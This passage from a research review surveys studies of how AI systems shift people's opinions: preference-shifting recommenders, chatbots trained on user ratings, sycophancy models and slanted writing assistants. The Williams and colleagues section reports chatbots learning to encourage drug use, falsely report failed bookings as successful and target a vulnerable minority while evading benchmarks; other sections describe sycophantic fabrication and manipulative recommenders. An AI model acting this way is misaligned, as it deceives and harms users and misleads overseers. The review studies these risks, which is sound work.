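Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Learners with the outer loop caused more change than learners without it only when their accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment drift apart, and what works in one copy may not work in another. They built the shift in users' interests into the simulation, so their finding is only that the outer loop increased it.

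### Intent, incentive and influence

Functional intent requires the system's behaviour to depend on its expected effect, so an incentive alone is not enough. Carroll and colleagues review several ways to make this idea precise enough to test. These accounts can give different answers even about the two-step learner in the click example.

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a system intends an action, roughly, if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a better expected result, judged by its own model of the world and its own goals. On this account, the two-step learner intends to show two alarming items.

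Under Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The two-step learner can observe clicks but not moods, so it arguably intends the second click but not the anxiety that makes that click more likely. A recommender that asked visitors how they felt and used the answers to choose the next item might intend both.

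Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system adapts when its effects change. To apply it, a researcher could remove the effect of alarming items on the next click and let the two-step learner retrain. The learner would switch to calm items, so it passes. A recommender with a fixed rule that alarming items always come first would keep showing them, and fail. A copy of the two-step learner that had stopped learning would also keep showing them. This suggests that the test applies to the learner and its training together, rather than to the program that people use.

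Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with an incentive to influence users may not act on it, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it has learned another strategy that works fairly well. Influence can also occur without an incentive. A program with random initial settings could, with very low probability, behave in the most manipulative way possible. More realistically, language models learn from internet text that includes manipulation, and may imitate it whether or not it works on the reader. The slant in GPT-4o's history summaries could have arisen in much the same way, without any reward for changing opinions.

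Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. Researchers can test, usually with simulated users, whether a particular algorithm will act on such an incentive.

### What a simulated user cannot establish

Simulation has practical advantages. Researchers can look up a simulated user's preferences at any moment, but with real people they can observe only choices that may reflect their preferences. Repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's approval to see whether it starts to deceive them would also be expensive and ethically doubtful.

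A simulation tests the learning algorithm. If simulated users click more when alarmed, the researcher can see whether and how quickly the algorithm learns to alarm them, and whether a safeguard prevents this. But the simulation cannot establish that real people react this way, or how many do, how strongly and for how long, because the researcher programmed the reaction. When a language model plays the user, its reactions are harder to predict, but they are still not evidence about people. A chatbot trained with such a simulated user might learn tactics that work on the model but not on people.

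### Recommenders that shift preferences

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that suggests 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this on research in which heavy exposure to opposing views sometimes made social media users more polarised, but they say their version is greatly simplified.

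Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning and found that it exploited its influence over every type of user except the centrist. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which showed how each user responded. It then switched to mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. When it returned to left-wing articles, they clicked on them more often than before. This strategy traded early clicks for later ones, as in the click example. They chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best available strategy, so the result shows which strategy gets the most reward in their simulation. A commercial system might not find such a strategy even if one existed.

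In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) needed a baseline for how preferences develop without a recommender. Their ideal was a user who could see and digest all the available content and had full control over how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substituted one who receives random recommendations. They call the changes in this user's preferences "natural preference shifts".

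Carroll and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to serve well. They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences or from the way their preferences would naturally shift. They scored the content users chose against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

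| Preferences used to score the content | Short-sighted | Long-run | Long-run with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural-shift preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored highest on the usual measure, engagement at the time. It did so by shifting users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, the content had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both baselines.

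Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the long-run recommender would act on its incentive. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so the recommender benefited from shifting users toward those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this.

Even with random recommendations, users' preferences drifted, in the opposite direction from the one in which the trained recommenders pushed them. Preferences can therefore shift naturally, and those shifts are not necessarily good. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues ask what to conclude if natural shifts would make users more polarised, or move them to the left or right. Penalising a recommender for departing from such a baseline would then favour changes that few people would defend. If the baseline is users' initial preferences instead, the recommender may fail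 to follow changes that users make on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics but whose recommender, still working from an old model of them, seldom shows them political content.

A real developer would have to estimate all these preferences from users' choices. Carroll and colleagues tested this by training a second model to infer simulated users' preferences from what they chose. When they used this model to train and evaluate recommenders, it correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it greatly overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised recommender, which changed its users most, giving 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was 15.15, close to the true score of 15.52.

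### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can learn from approval much as recommenders learn from clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that newer ones have since replaced, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same model also played the users and supplied the ratings, except in one setting where GPT-4o-mini, another small model, supplied them. After each round of conversations, the researchers retrained the chatbot on the ratings and started again. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

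They tried four kinds of conversation, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all of them, usually within a few rounds.

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, even extreme ones.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
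- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

Only some of these cases involve an incentive to change the user. The therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, and users rewarded replies for agreeing with what they already wanted or believed, so any further effect on them would have been a by-product. In the booking conversations, users gave a good rating because they had come to believe something false. In the advice conversations, the good rating came after users had acted on the advice. In that case, changing the user did lead to a reward, but only because Williams and colleagues decided that users would enjoy the harmful activity and rate the chatbot more highly afterwards, an assumption the researchers themselves describe as unrealistic.

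Most people presumably do not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users, only some of whom rated harmful replies highly. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and give them harmful replies, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe them as gullible. If real users behaved like this, an average over all users would hardly reveal the harm.

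Standard tests did not reveal it either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and in the 2% case the differences disappeared. Adding conventional safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

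Williams and colleagues had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often appeared willing to deceive people for their own benefit. The reasoning a language model writes down does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about whether the model had functional intent.

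Training another 2024 model family, Gemma-2, produced similar behaviour, so the result is not specific to one model. It depends on some users rewarding harmful replies, and Williams and colleagues argue that it matters as long as a small minority of real people would do so. That seems plausible, but no simulation can estimate how large that minority is.

### A perfectly logical user and an agreeable chatbot

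Some people have reportedly become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a sycophantic chatbot could do this even to a user who reasons perfectly. The paper simulates both the user and the chatbot as short sets of equations, without a language model.

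The user wants to know whether a statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure of it. The statement is true. In each of 100 rounds, the user expresses an opinion chosen at random in proportion to their confidence, so a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says they are safe 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the opposite. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just expressed, and makes it up if necessary. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

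Each report multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so an undecided user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after hearing twelve more reports for it than against it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, because most reports support the truth.

Now suppose the chatbot is sycophantic in 80% of rounds. When the user is undecided, 48% of its reports support the falsehood (80% of 50%, plus 20% of 40%). If a chance run of such reports makes the user 80% confident in the falsehood, the share rises to 72%. If the user becomes 80% confident in the truth, it falls to 24%. The chatbot pushes users further in whichever direction they lean. In the simulations, some users soon became sure of the truth, while others became just as sure of the falsehood.

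Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% confident in the falsehood. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds misled significantly more users than an impartial one, and a chatbot that was always sycophantic misled half of its users. To separate the effect of agreement from that of inaccuracy, the researchers also tested a chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot misled fewer people than the sycophantic one at every level.

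Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false helped but did not solve the problem. When it has two facts to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the falsehood, so it can often agree with a mistaken user by choosing what to mention.

The researchers also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. These users were much harder to mislead. A chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds still misled more of them than an impartial one, but above 50% they tended to notice the sycophancy and discount what the chatbot said. They had more trouble with a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts, probably because selected facts show fewer signs of bias than invented ones.

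The sycophantic chatbot in this model has limited functional intent, because it chooses each report for its expected effect on the user's belief. But it doesn't plan beyond the current round, and it has no preference between truth and falsehood. The user's eventual certainty is a by-product of the chatbot trying to agree with them in each round.

Chandra and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, since an ideal reasoner should do at least as well as a human. This is reasonable for people who, like the simulated user, have no source of information except the chatbot and cannot leave. But a real person can ask a doctor, look something up or lose interest. The uninformed user also reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. People who never trusted chatbots much could reason far less well and still be harder to mislead.

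## Experiments on opinions: ordinary chatbot answers and writing suggestions

Researchers have also run large randomised experiments in which people read AI summaries, discussed policy with a chatbot, or wrote short essays with AI text suggestions. Nobody told the models that wrote the default summaries or discussed policy to take a side. In the writing experiments, the researchers deliberately slanted the suggestions, which limits what the results can show about the assistants people use.

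### A default slant and a requested one

Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a liberal and a conservative version of each default history summary. They gave the model a set of political opinions drawn from survey data and had it write as someone who held them. The slanted versions were still factually accurate.

| Text | Average opinion (1 to 5, higher is more liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
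|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers in the same direction as the liberal ones, but about half as far. The conservative summaries moved readers in the opposite direction by about as much as the default ones did. Wikipedia is again only a point of comparison, not a neutral text.

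The effect of the default summaries is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no statistically significant effect in any group, while the liberal summaries shifted opinions in all three groups by 0.18 to 0.21 points.

Sample size may be part of the explanation. With a third of the readers, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide, so an effect that only just showed up in the whole sample would usually go undetected in a group that size. But a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, gave moderate support to no effect in each group. Alternatively, chance may have put slightly more liberals among the readers of the default summaries. That would raise the group's average without anyone changing their mind, and comparing liberals only with liberals would remove most of that increase.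 Overall, the experiment is good evidence that framing can shift opinions and weaker evidence that GPT-4o's default framing did.

The slant in GPT-4o's summaries seems to extend beyond the Seattle strike and the student protests. Shu and colleagues found that its default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing. The slant remained when they dropped the instruction to write as a historian and teacher, so that role probably didn't cause it. They did not test these extra summaries on readers, and other models may lean less or differently.

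### Discussing policy with a chatbot

A conversation gives a model more chances to influence someone than a single summary does. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 people in the United States each talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. All six date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them.

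The conversations covered 65 policy proposals in 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. One proposal was a wealth tax, and another was that chatbots should be inoffensive by default. Each participant rated the proposals in one topic on a scale from 0 to 10, talked with the model, and rated them again. On average they talked for ten minutes and sent 6.6 messages.

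The researchers wanted to test the models' default behavior, so the only standing instruction they gave them was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Participants started from a prewritten message, which they could edit, saying that they were taking part in a survey and asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. Most people don't raise politics with a chatbot in that way, and the wording may have made the models more even-handed than usual.

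A randomly chosen quarter of the participants talked about travel instead. This control group was especially important because half the topics concerned chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot could change what someone thinks about chatbots whatever the conversation is about.

### Why before-and-after movement overstates influence

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about US politics and 1.30 points on the questions about chatbots.

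These averages count every change as positive, whether the rating rose or fell, so they don't show that the chatbots moved people by about a point. Suppose Ann rates a proposal 6 and then 7, while Ben rates it 7 and then 6, and neither has really changed their mind. Their average movement is one point, although the net change is zero.

People rarely give the same answer twice on an eleven-point scale. If their answers vary randomly around a fixed opinion, with a standard deviation of σ, two answers to the same question will differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. A standard deviation of 0.8 points would therefore make answers move by 0.9 points on average without any influence. People may also revise an answer just because the first questionnaire got them thinking.

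The travel group had the same random variation and filled in the same questionnaire, so the chatbots' influence is the change in views that remains after subtracting the travel group's change. Hewitt and colleagues found that discussing the issue changed views significantly more than discussing travel did. But the figures of 0.94 and 1.30 are from before this subtraction, so they still include the ordinary variation.

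### Deliberative polls as a standard for good influence

Judging whether a chatbot moved people in the right direction on a wealth tax requires knowing whether the tax is a good idea. Hewitt and colleagues avoid that question by comparing the chatbots with a process that many people already consider a fair way to change minds.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their views on policies, then give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together in small groups. The participants discuss the policies with people who disagree with them, and they question experts from competing sides. The organisers then poll them again. The change in average opinion indicates how the public's views might shift if people had the time and resources to study the policies.

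Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept this procedure as legitimate without agreeing on which way opinions should move. Participants also tend to know more afterwards, and those who change their minds mostly do so for reasons they endorse. If a chatbot shifts opinions in much the same way, that is some evidence that its influence is benign, while a very different shift would be a reason to investigate.

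All 65 proposals came from four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after talking to a chatbot with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support through deliberation also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. An association that strong would occur by chance only about once or twice in a hundred tries, for both the political questions and the questions about chatbots. The travel group's changes showed no detectable association with the polls. However, that group was only a third the size of the other, so a weak association would have been harder to detect.

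This is only partly reassuring, because the association holds across the whole set of proposals, and a model could mislead people about a few of them and still do well. A chatbot and a group discussion could also push opinions in the same direction for different reasons. Hewitt and colleagues say the mechanisms might be quite different, and they advise against using their benchmark as a training target.

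Deliberation in the polls had brought participants closer together, lowering the standard deviation of their answers by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose instead, by 0.11 points for the political questions and 0.10 for the others. This rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). The conversations may have spread opinions out, or the spread may have grown partly because people answered the same questions twice.

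The gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the deliberative polls, by 0.31 points, but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest the chatbots' sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Every deliberative poll has some bias, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants in both the polls and the experiment were American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out issues such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed. And a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the poll did, in which case its score on the benchmark would be wrongly lowered.

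The six models had very similar effects on opinions, and no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. A company would therefore have learned very little about its model's influence from user ratings alone.

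### Writing with a slanted assistant

Autocomplete suggests words while people are still working out what to say. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these suggestions can change writers' opinions as well as their text. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society.

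One group wrote without help. The others had an assistant that ran on a 2022 version of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, it suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key. In one group, a hidden instruction made the model generate text arguing that social media is good for society, and in another, that it is bad.

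Sentences by people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group's to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Two findings suggest that people were not just accepting text to get the job done. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant. The effect was also present, though smaller, among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences.

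After the task, the researchers asked participants for their own opinion. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions the other way by nearly as much (d = 0.19). Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain both results.

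Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people asked beforehand might have felt committed to their first answer. The assistants had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people apparently remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their new one than it had been.

Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions supported their opinion, only 10% said the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced. When the suggestions opposed their opinion, 30% said so, but more than half still found the assistant balanced.

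Several of the same researchers later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, offered some of them suggestions in favour of testing (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). On a five-point scale, the opinions of those offered suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote unaided. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.5 points, which would be typical of such a scale, this is a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

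One group in this experiment read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and got no suggestions as they typed. The list influenced them less than the suggestions influenced the people who wrote with the assistant. The effect therefore came partly from writing with the assistant, not only from the information in its arguments.

Yet opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggestions. These users chose to accept none rather than being randomly assigned to do so, so they may have differed from other participants from the start. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started further than average from the AI's position, which makes their shift towards it harder to dismiss.

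Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People might adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinion from it. Writing might also make one side's arguments easier to recall. Jakesch and colleagues found that the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, with no sign that it gradually won them over. This also suggests that argument alone does not explain the effect.

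The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could track how each person's views changed. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some had a writing assistant that used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and its suggestions were liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Their views moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not change. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

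Some participants in this experiment were warned about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others were told about it right after. Neither message significantly reduced the shift. According to a passage quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, the messages resembled the brief, general notices in real products, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. A more specific warning might work better, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a reduction in acquired bias in a different task, classifying tissue samples.

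### What a planted slant can show

In these writing experiments, the researchers slanted the AI on purpose. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed that a biased assistant can influence people, and that people mostly don't notice the bias. They did not measure how often real assistants are biased, on which subjects or how strongly. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences their assistants suggested took the intended side. An assistant that leaned one way in 55% of its suggestions would presumably have a much smaller effect, but these results don't show how much smaller.

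When setting up their assistant, Jakesch and colleagues first gave GPT-3 its assigned opinion in a single hidden instruction at the start of the text. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model dropped that opinion and continued the participant's argument, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the latest sentence. A commercial assistant without such instructions might therefore strengthen writers' existing opinions more than it changes them.

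Evidence about real slants has to come from a model's default output. Shu and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4o's history summaries provides such evidence, but only for one model and one kind of subject. Together with the writing experiments, it suggests a risk that a model with a similar slant could influence people more as a writing assistant than as a source of summaries. No experiment here has tested this.

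### Changing beliefs without trying to persuade

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people who believe them often resist correction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking to a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but they had told the chatbot to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they tested whether that instruction was necessary.

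Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model condensed this into one sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50. After three rounds of conversation with a January 2024 version of GPT-4, participants rated the sentence again. The first study had 1,290 participants, and GPT-4's instructions differed between groups.

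When GPT-4 had instructions to persuade people out of the theory, average belief fell by 10.9 points. When it had instructions to provide accurate information about the evidence instead, belief fell by 11.6 points, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two results. When it had to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

The study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the original effect. The results are compatible with the informing chatbot being anywhere from almost four points less effective than the persuading one to almost five points more effective. So an instruction to persuade might still increase the effect, but a chatbot can evidently produce a large change without one.

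Some of the fall would have happened anyway. Among people selected for high ratings, a few will have given an unusually high answer the first time and will give a more typical one the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Costello and colleagues measured this in a second study, of 903 people talking to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Belief fell by 1.4 points among those who chatted about an unrelated subject and by 14.6 points among those whose chatbot tried to persuade them. The second study did not test the informing chatbot, so the 11.6-point fall with that chatbot has no control group for comparison. If regression to the mean was similar in the first study, it would account for only a small part of that fall.

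The researchers also had a model rate what GPT-4 wrote. The informing version rebutted people's claims with evidence about as much as the persuading version, but tried much less to build rapport. The version without facts made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups, and relied more on stories and emotional appeals. The researchers told another group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. Like the failed warnings about autocomplete, this suggests that knowing about an attempt at influence gives people limited protection.

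The informing chatbot's influence was not quite unintended, because the researchers were studying how to reduce conspiracy beliefs and instructed it to explain why the claims behind the theory were true or false. But someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether a theory is true would probably get a similar answer, even if its developer didn't intend to change anyone's mind. When the theory is false, most people would also welcome this kind of influence.

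### Compared with models told to persuade

The sizes of these effects depend on the audience and the baseline as well as on what the model did.

| Experiment | What the model did | Compared with | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Wrote a default history summary | Reading Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Shu and colleagues | Wrote a summary with a liberal slant, as instructed | Reading Wikipedia | 0.28 |
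| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested text with a planted slant | Writing alone | 0.22 and 0.19 |
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Informed people about a conspiracy theory | The same people beforehand | 0.57 |
| Costello and colleagues, first study | Tried to persuade people out of it | The same people beforehand | 0.54 |
| Costello and colleagues, second study | Tried to persuade people out of it | Chatting about something else | 0.88 |

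The figure of 0.88 is much larger than the others, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. They divided the difference between the groups, about 13 points, by the standard deviation of ratings before the conversation. Those ratings varied little because everyone had to start at 50 or above. In the first study, ratings after the persuading conversation varied much more, with a standard deviation of 24.6. Dividing by that instead would give a d of about 0.53. People who are nearly certain of something false also have more room to change their minds than moderates reading about a strike.

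The effect of instructing a model to persuade varied across these studies. The explicitly liberal history summaries had twice the effect of the default ones. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts in their policy conversations as modest compared with those in earlier research that told models to persuade. For conspiracy theories, instructions to inform and to persuade had about the same effect, probably because an accurate account of the evidence already counts against a false theory. On a wealth tax, there are true and relevant facts on both sides, and an instruction to persuade determines which of them the reader sees.

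If people are persuaded largely by facts, a model can influence them through its choice of facts without being instructed to. Lin and colleagues (2025), cited by Costello and colleagues, found that AI election canvassers in Canada and Poland became far less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. GPT-4o's default history summaries were accurate, so any slant in them had to come from emphasis and wording. Checking such a text for errors would not reveal its influence on readers.

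There is less evidence on how long these effects last. Costello and colleagues report that the reduction in belief from their 2024 work was still present after two months, but that chatbot was instructed to persuade. The experiments on policy conversations, writing suggestions and history summaries measured opinions soon after a single session. Many people use the same assistant every day, and a small shift could fade between sessions or build up over them.

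## Experiments on repeated use and on systems that agree with the user

To find out whether small shifts build up, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly and measure what they have learned separately from the immediate effect of the advice on their screen. Glickman and Sharot (2024) did this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task simple enough to reveal a bias of a few percentage points.

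### A bias that grew over 300 trials

Glickman and Sharot first showed 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second. Participants judged whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On 300 new arrays, again half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. A version trained on the correct answers was right 96% of the time, so the network was capable of reading the faces. It amplified the bias because the human judgements were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict the answer, a learner can improve its score by favouring the more common answer.

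Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation with random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The network learned to call every array sad, which matches 53% of the labels, while calling half the arrays sad would match only 50%. When the labels were accurate except for the same 3% bias toward "more sad", the network reproduced the bias without increasing it.

Next, 50 new people did the task. In 150 trials on their own, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they answered, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 32.72% of trials where the network disagreed with them and 0.3% of trials where it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer changed 3.97% of their answers.

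The main result is that the share of "more sad" answers people gave before seeing the network's answer rose from 50.72% in the first 50 trials with the network to 61.44% in the last 50. The average over all 300 trials was 56.3% (d = 0.84 compared with the baseline).

### Why the early answers show learning

Participants judged each new array before seeing the network's answer, so they had nothing to copy or defer to when they gave their initial answers. If the network had only made people comply, their revised answers would have become biased while their initial answers stayed at the baseline. But the initial answers shifted, so the cause must be something that happened in earlier trials.

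It is less clear whether people came to see the faces as sadder or decided that "more sad" was the better guess when they were unsure. Participants earned a small bonus for good performance, so anyone who thought the network was better at the task had a sensible reason to adopt its tendencies.

The experiment also did not test whether the bias carried over after participants stopped working with the network, because their answers shifted while they were still working with it. Glickman and Sharot say more research is needed to establish how long the bias lasts.

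### Human partners and false labels

Tiredness could also change people's answers over 300 trials, so a comparison group is needed. Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. These people studied the first group's judgements and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. When another 50 participants worked with these human answers, their own initial answers did not become more biased.

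This could be because the human answers were less biased than the network's, or because people take an AI's answers more seriously. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two more groups about whether their partner was a human or an AI.

| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after disagreement | Rise in initial "more sad" answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
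| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers. They deferred to human answers labelled as AI almost as often as to real AI answers, but their initial answers shifted less than half as much. How often people accept advice is therefore a poor measure of how much they learn from it. Each group had only 50 people, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

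### Accurate algorithms and default images

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with each of three simple algorithms for 30 trials. One was always accurate, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made random errors that were just as large on average.

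After working with the biased algorithm, participants overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at baseline. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In both cases, they again gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's. Other groups used only one algorithm for longer and changed more, but those with the biased algorithm adopted only about a fifth of its error.

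Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both.

The researchers had programmed these biases themselves, so they also tested a real system. They asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photos of a financial manager without specifying race or gender, and 85% of the images showed White men. In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

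The difference between the groups was moderate (d = 0.46). Participants made their later choices without the images in front of them, so this shows carry-over, though only within a single session. It is also an example of influence from latent bias, since the request did not specify White men.

### Advice that follows or reverses a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biased advice could also reduce a prejudice. Across four experiments, 782 people saw strangers' faces and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. They judged 24 faces on their own, then 24 others with what they believed was advice from an AI. The researchers scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, then compared the traits participants chose for male and female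 faces.

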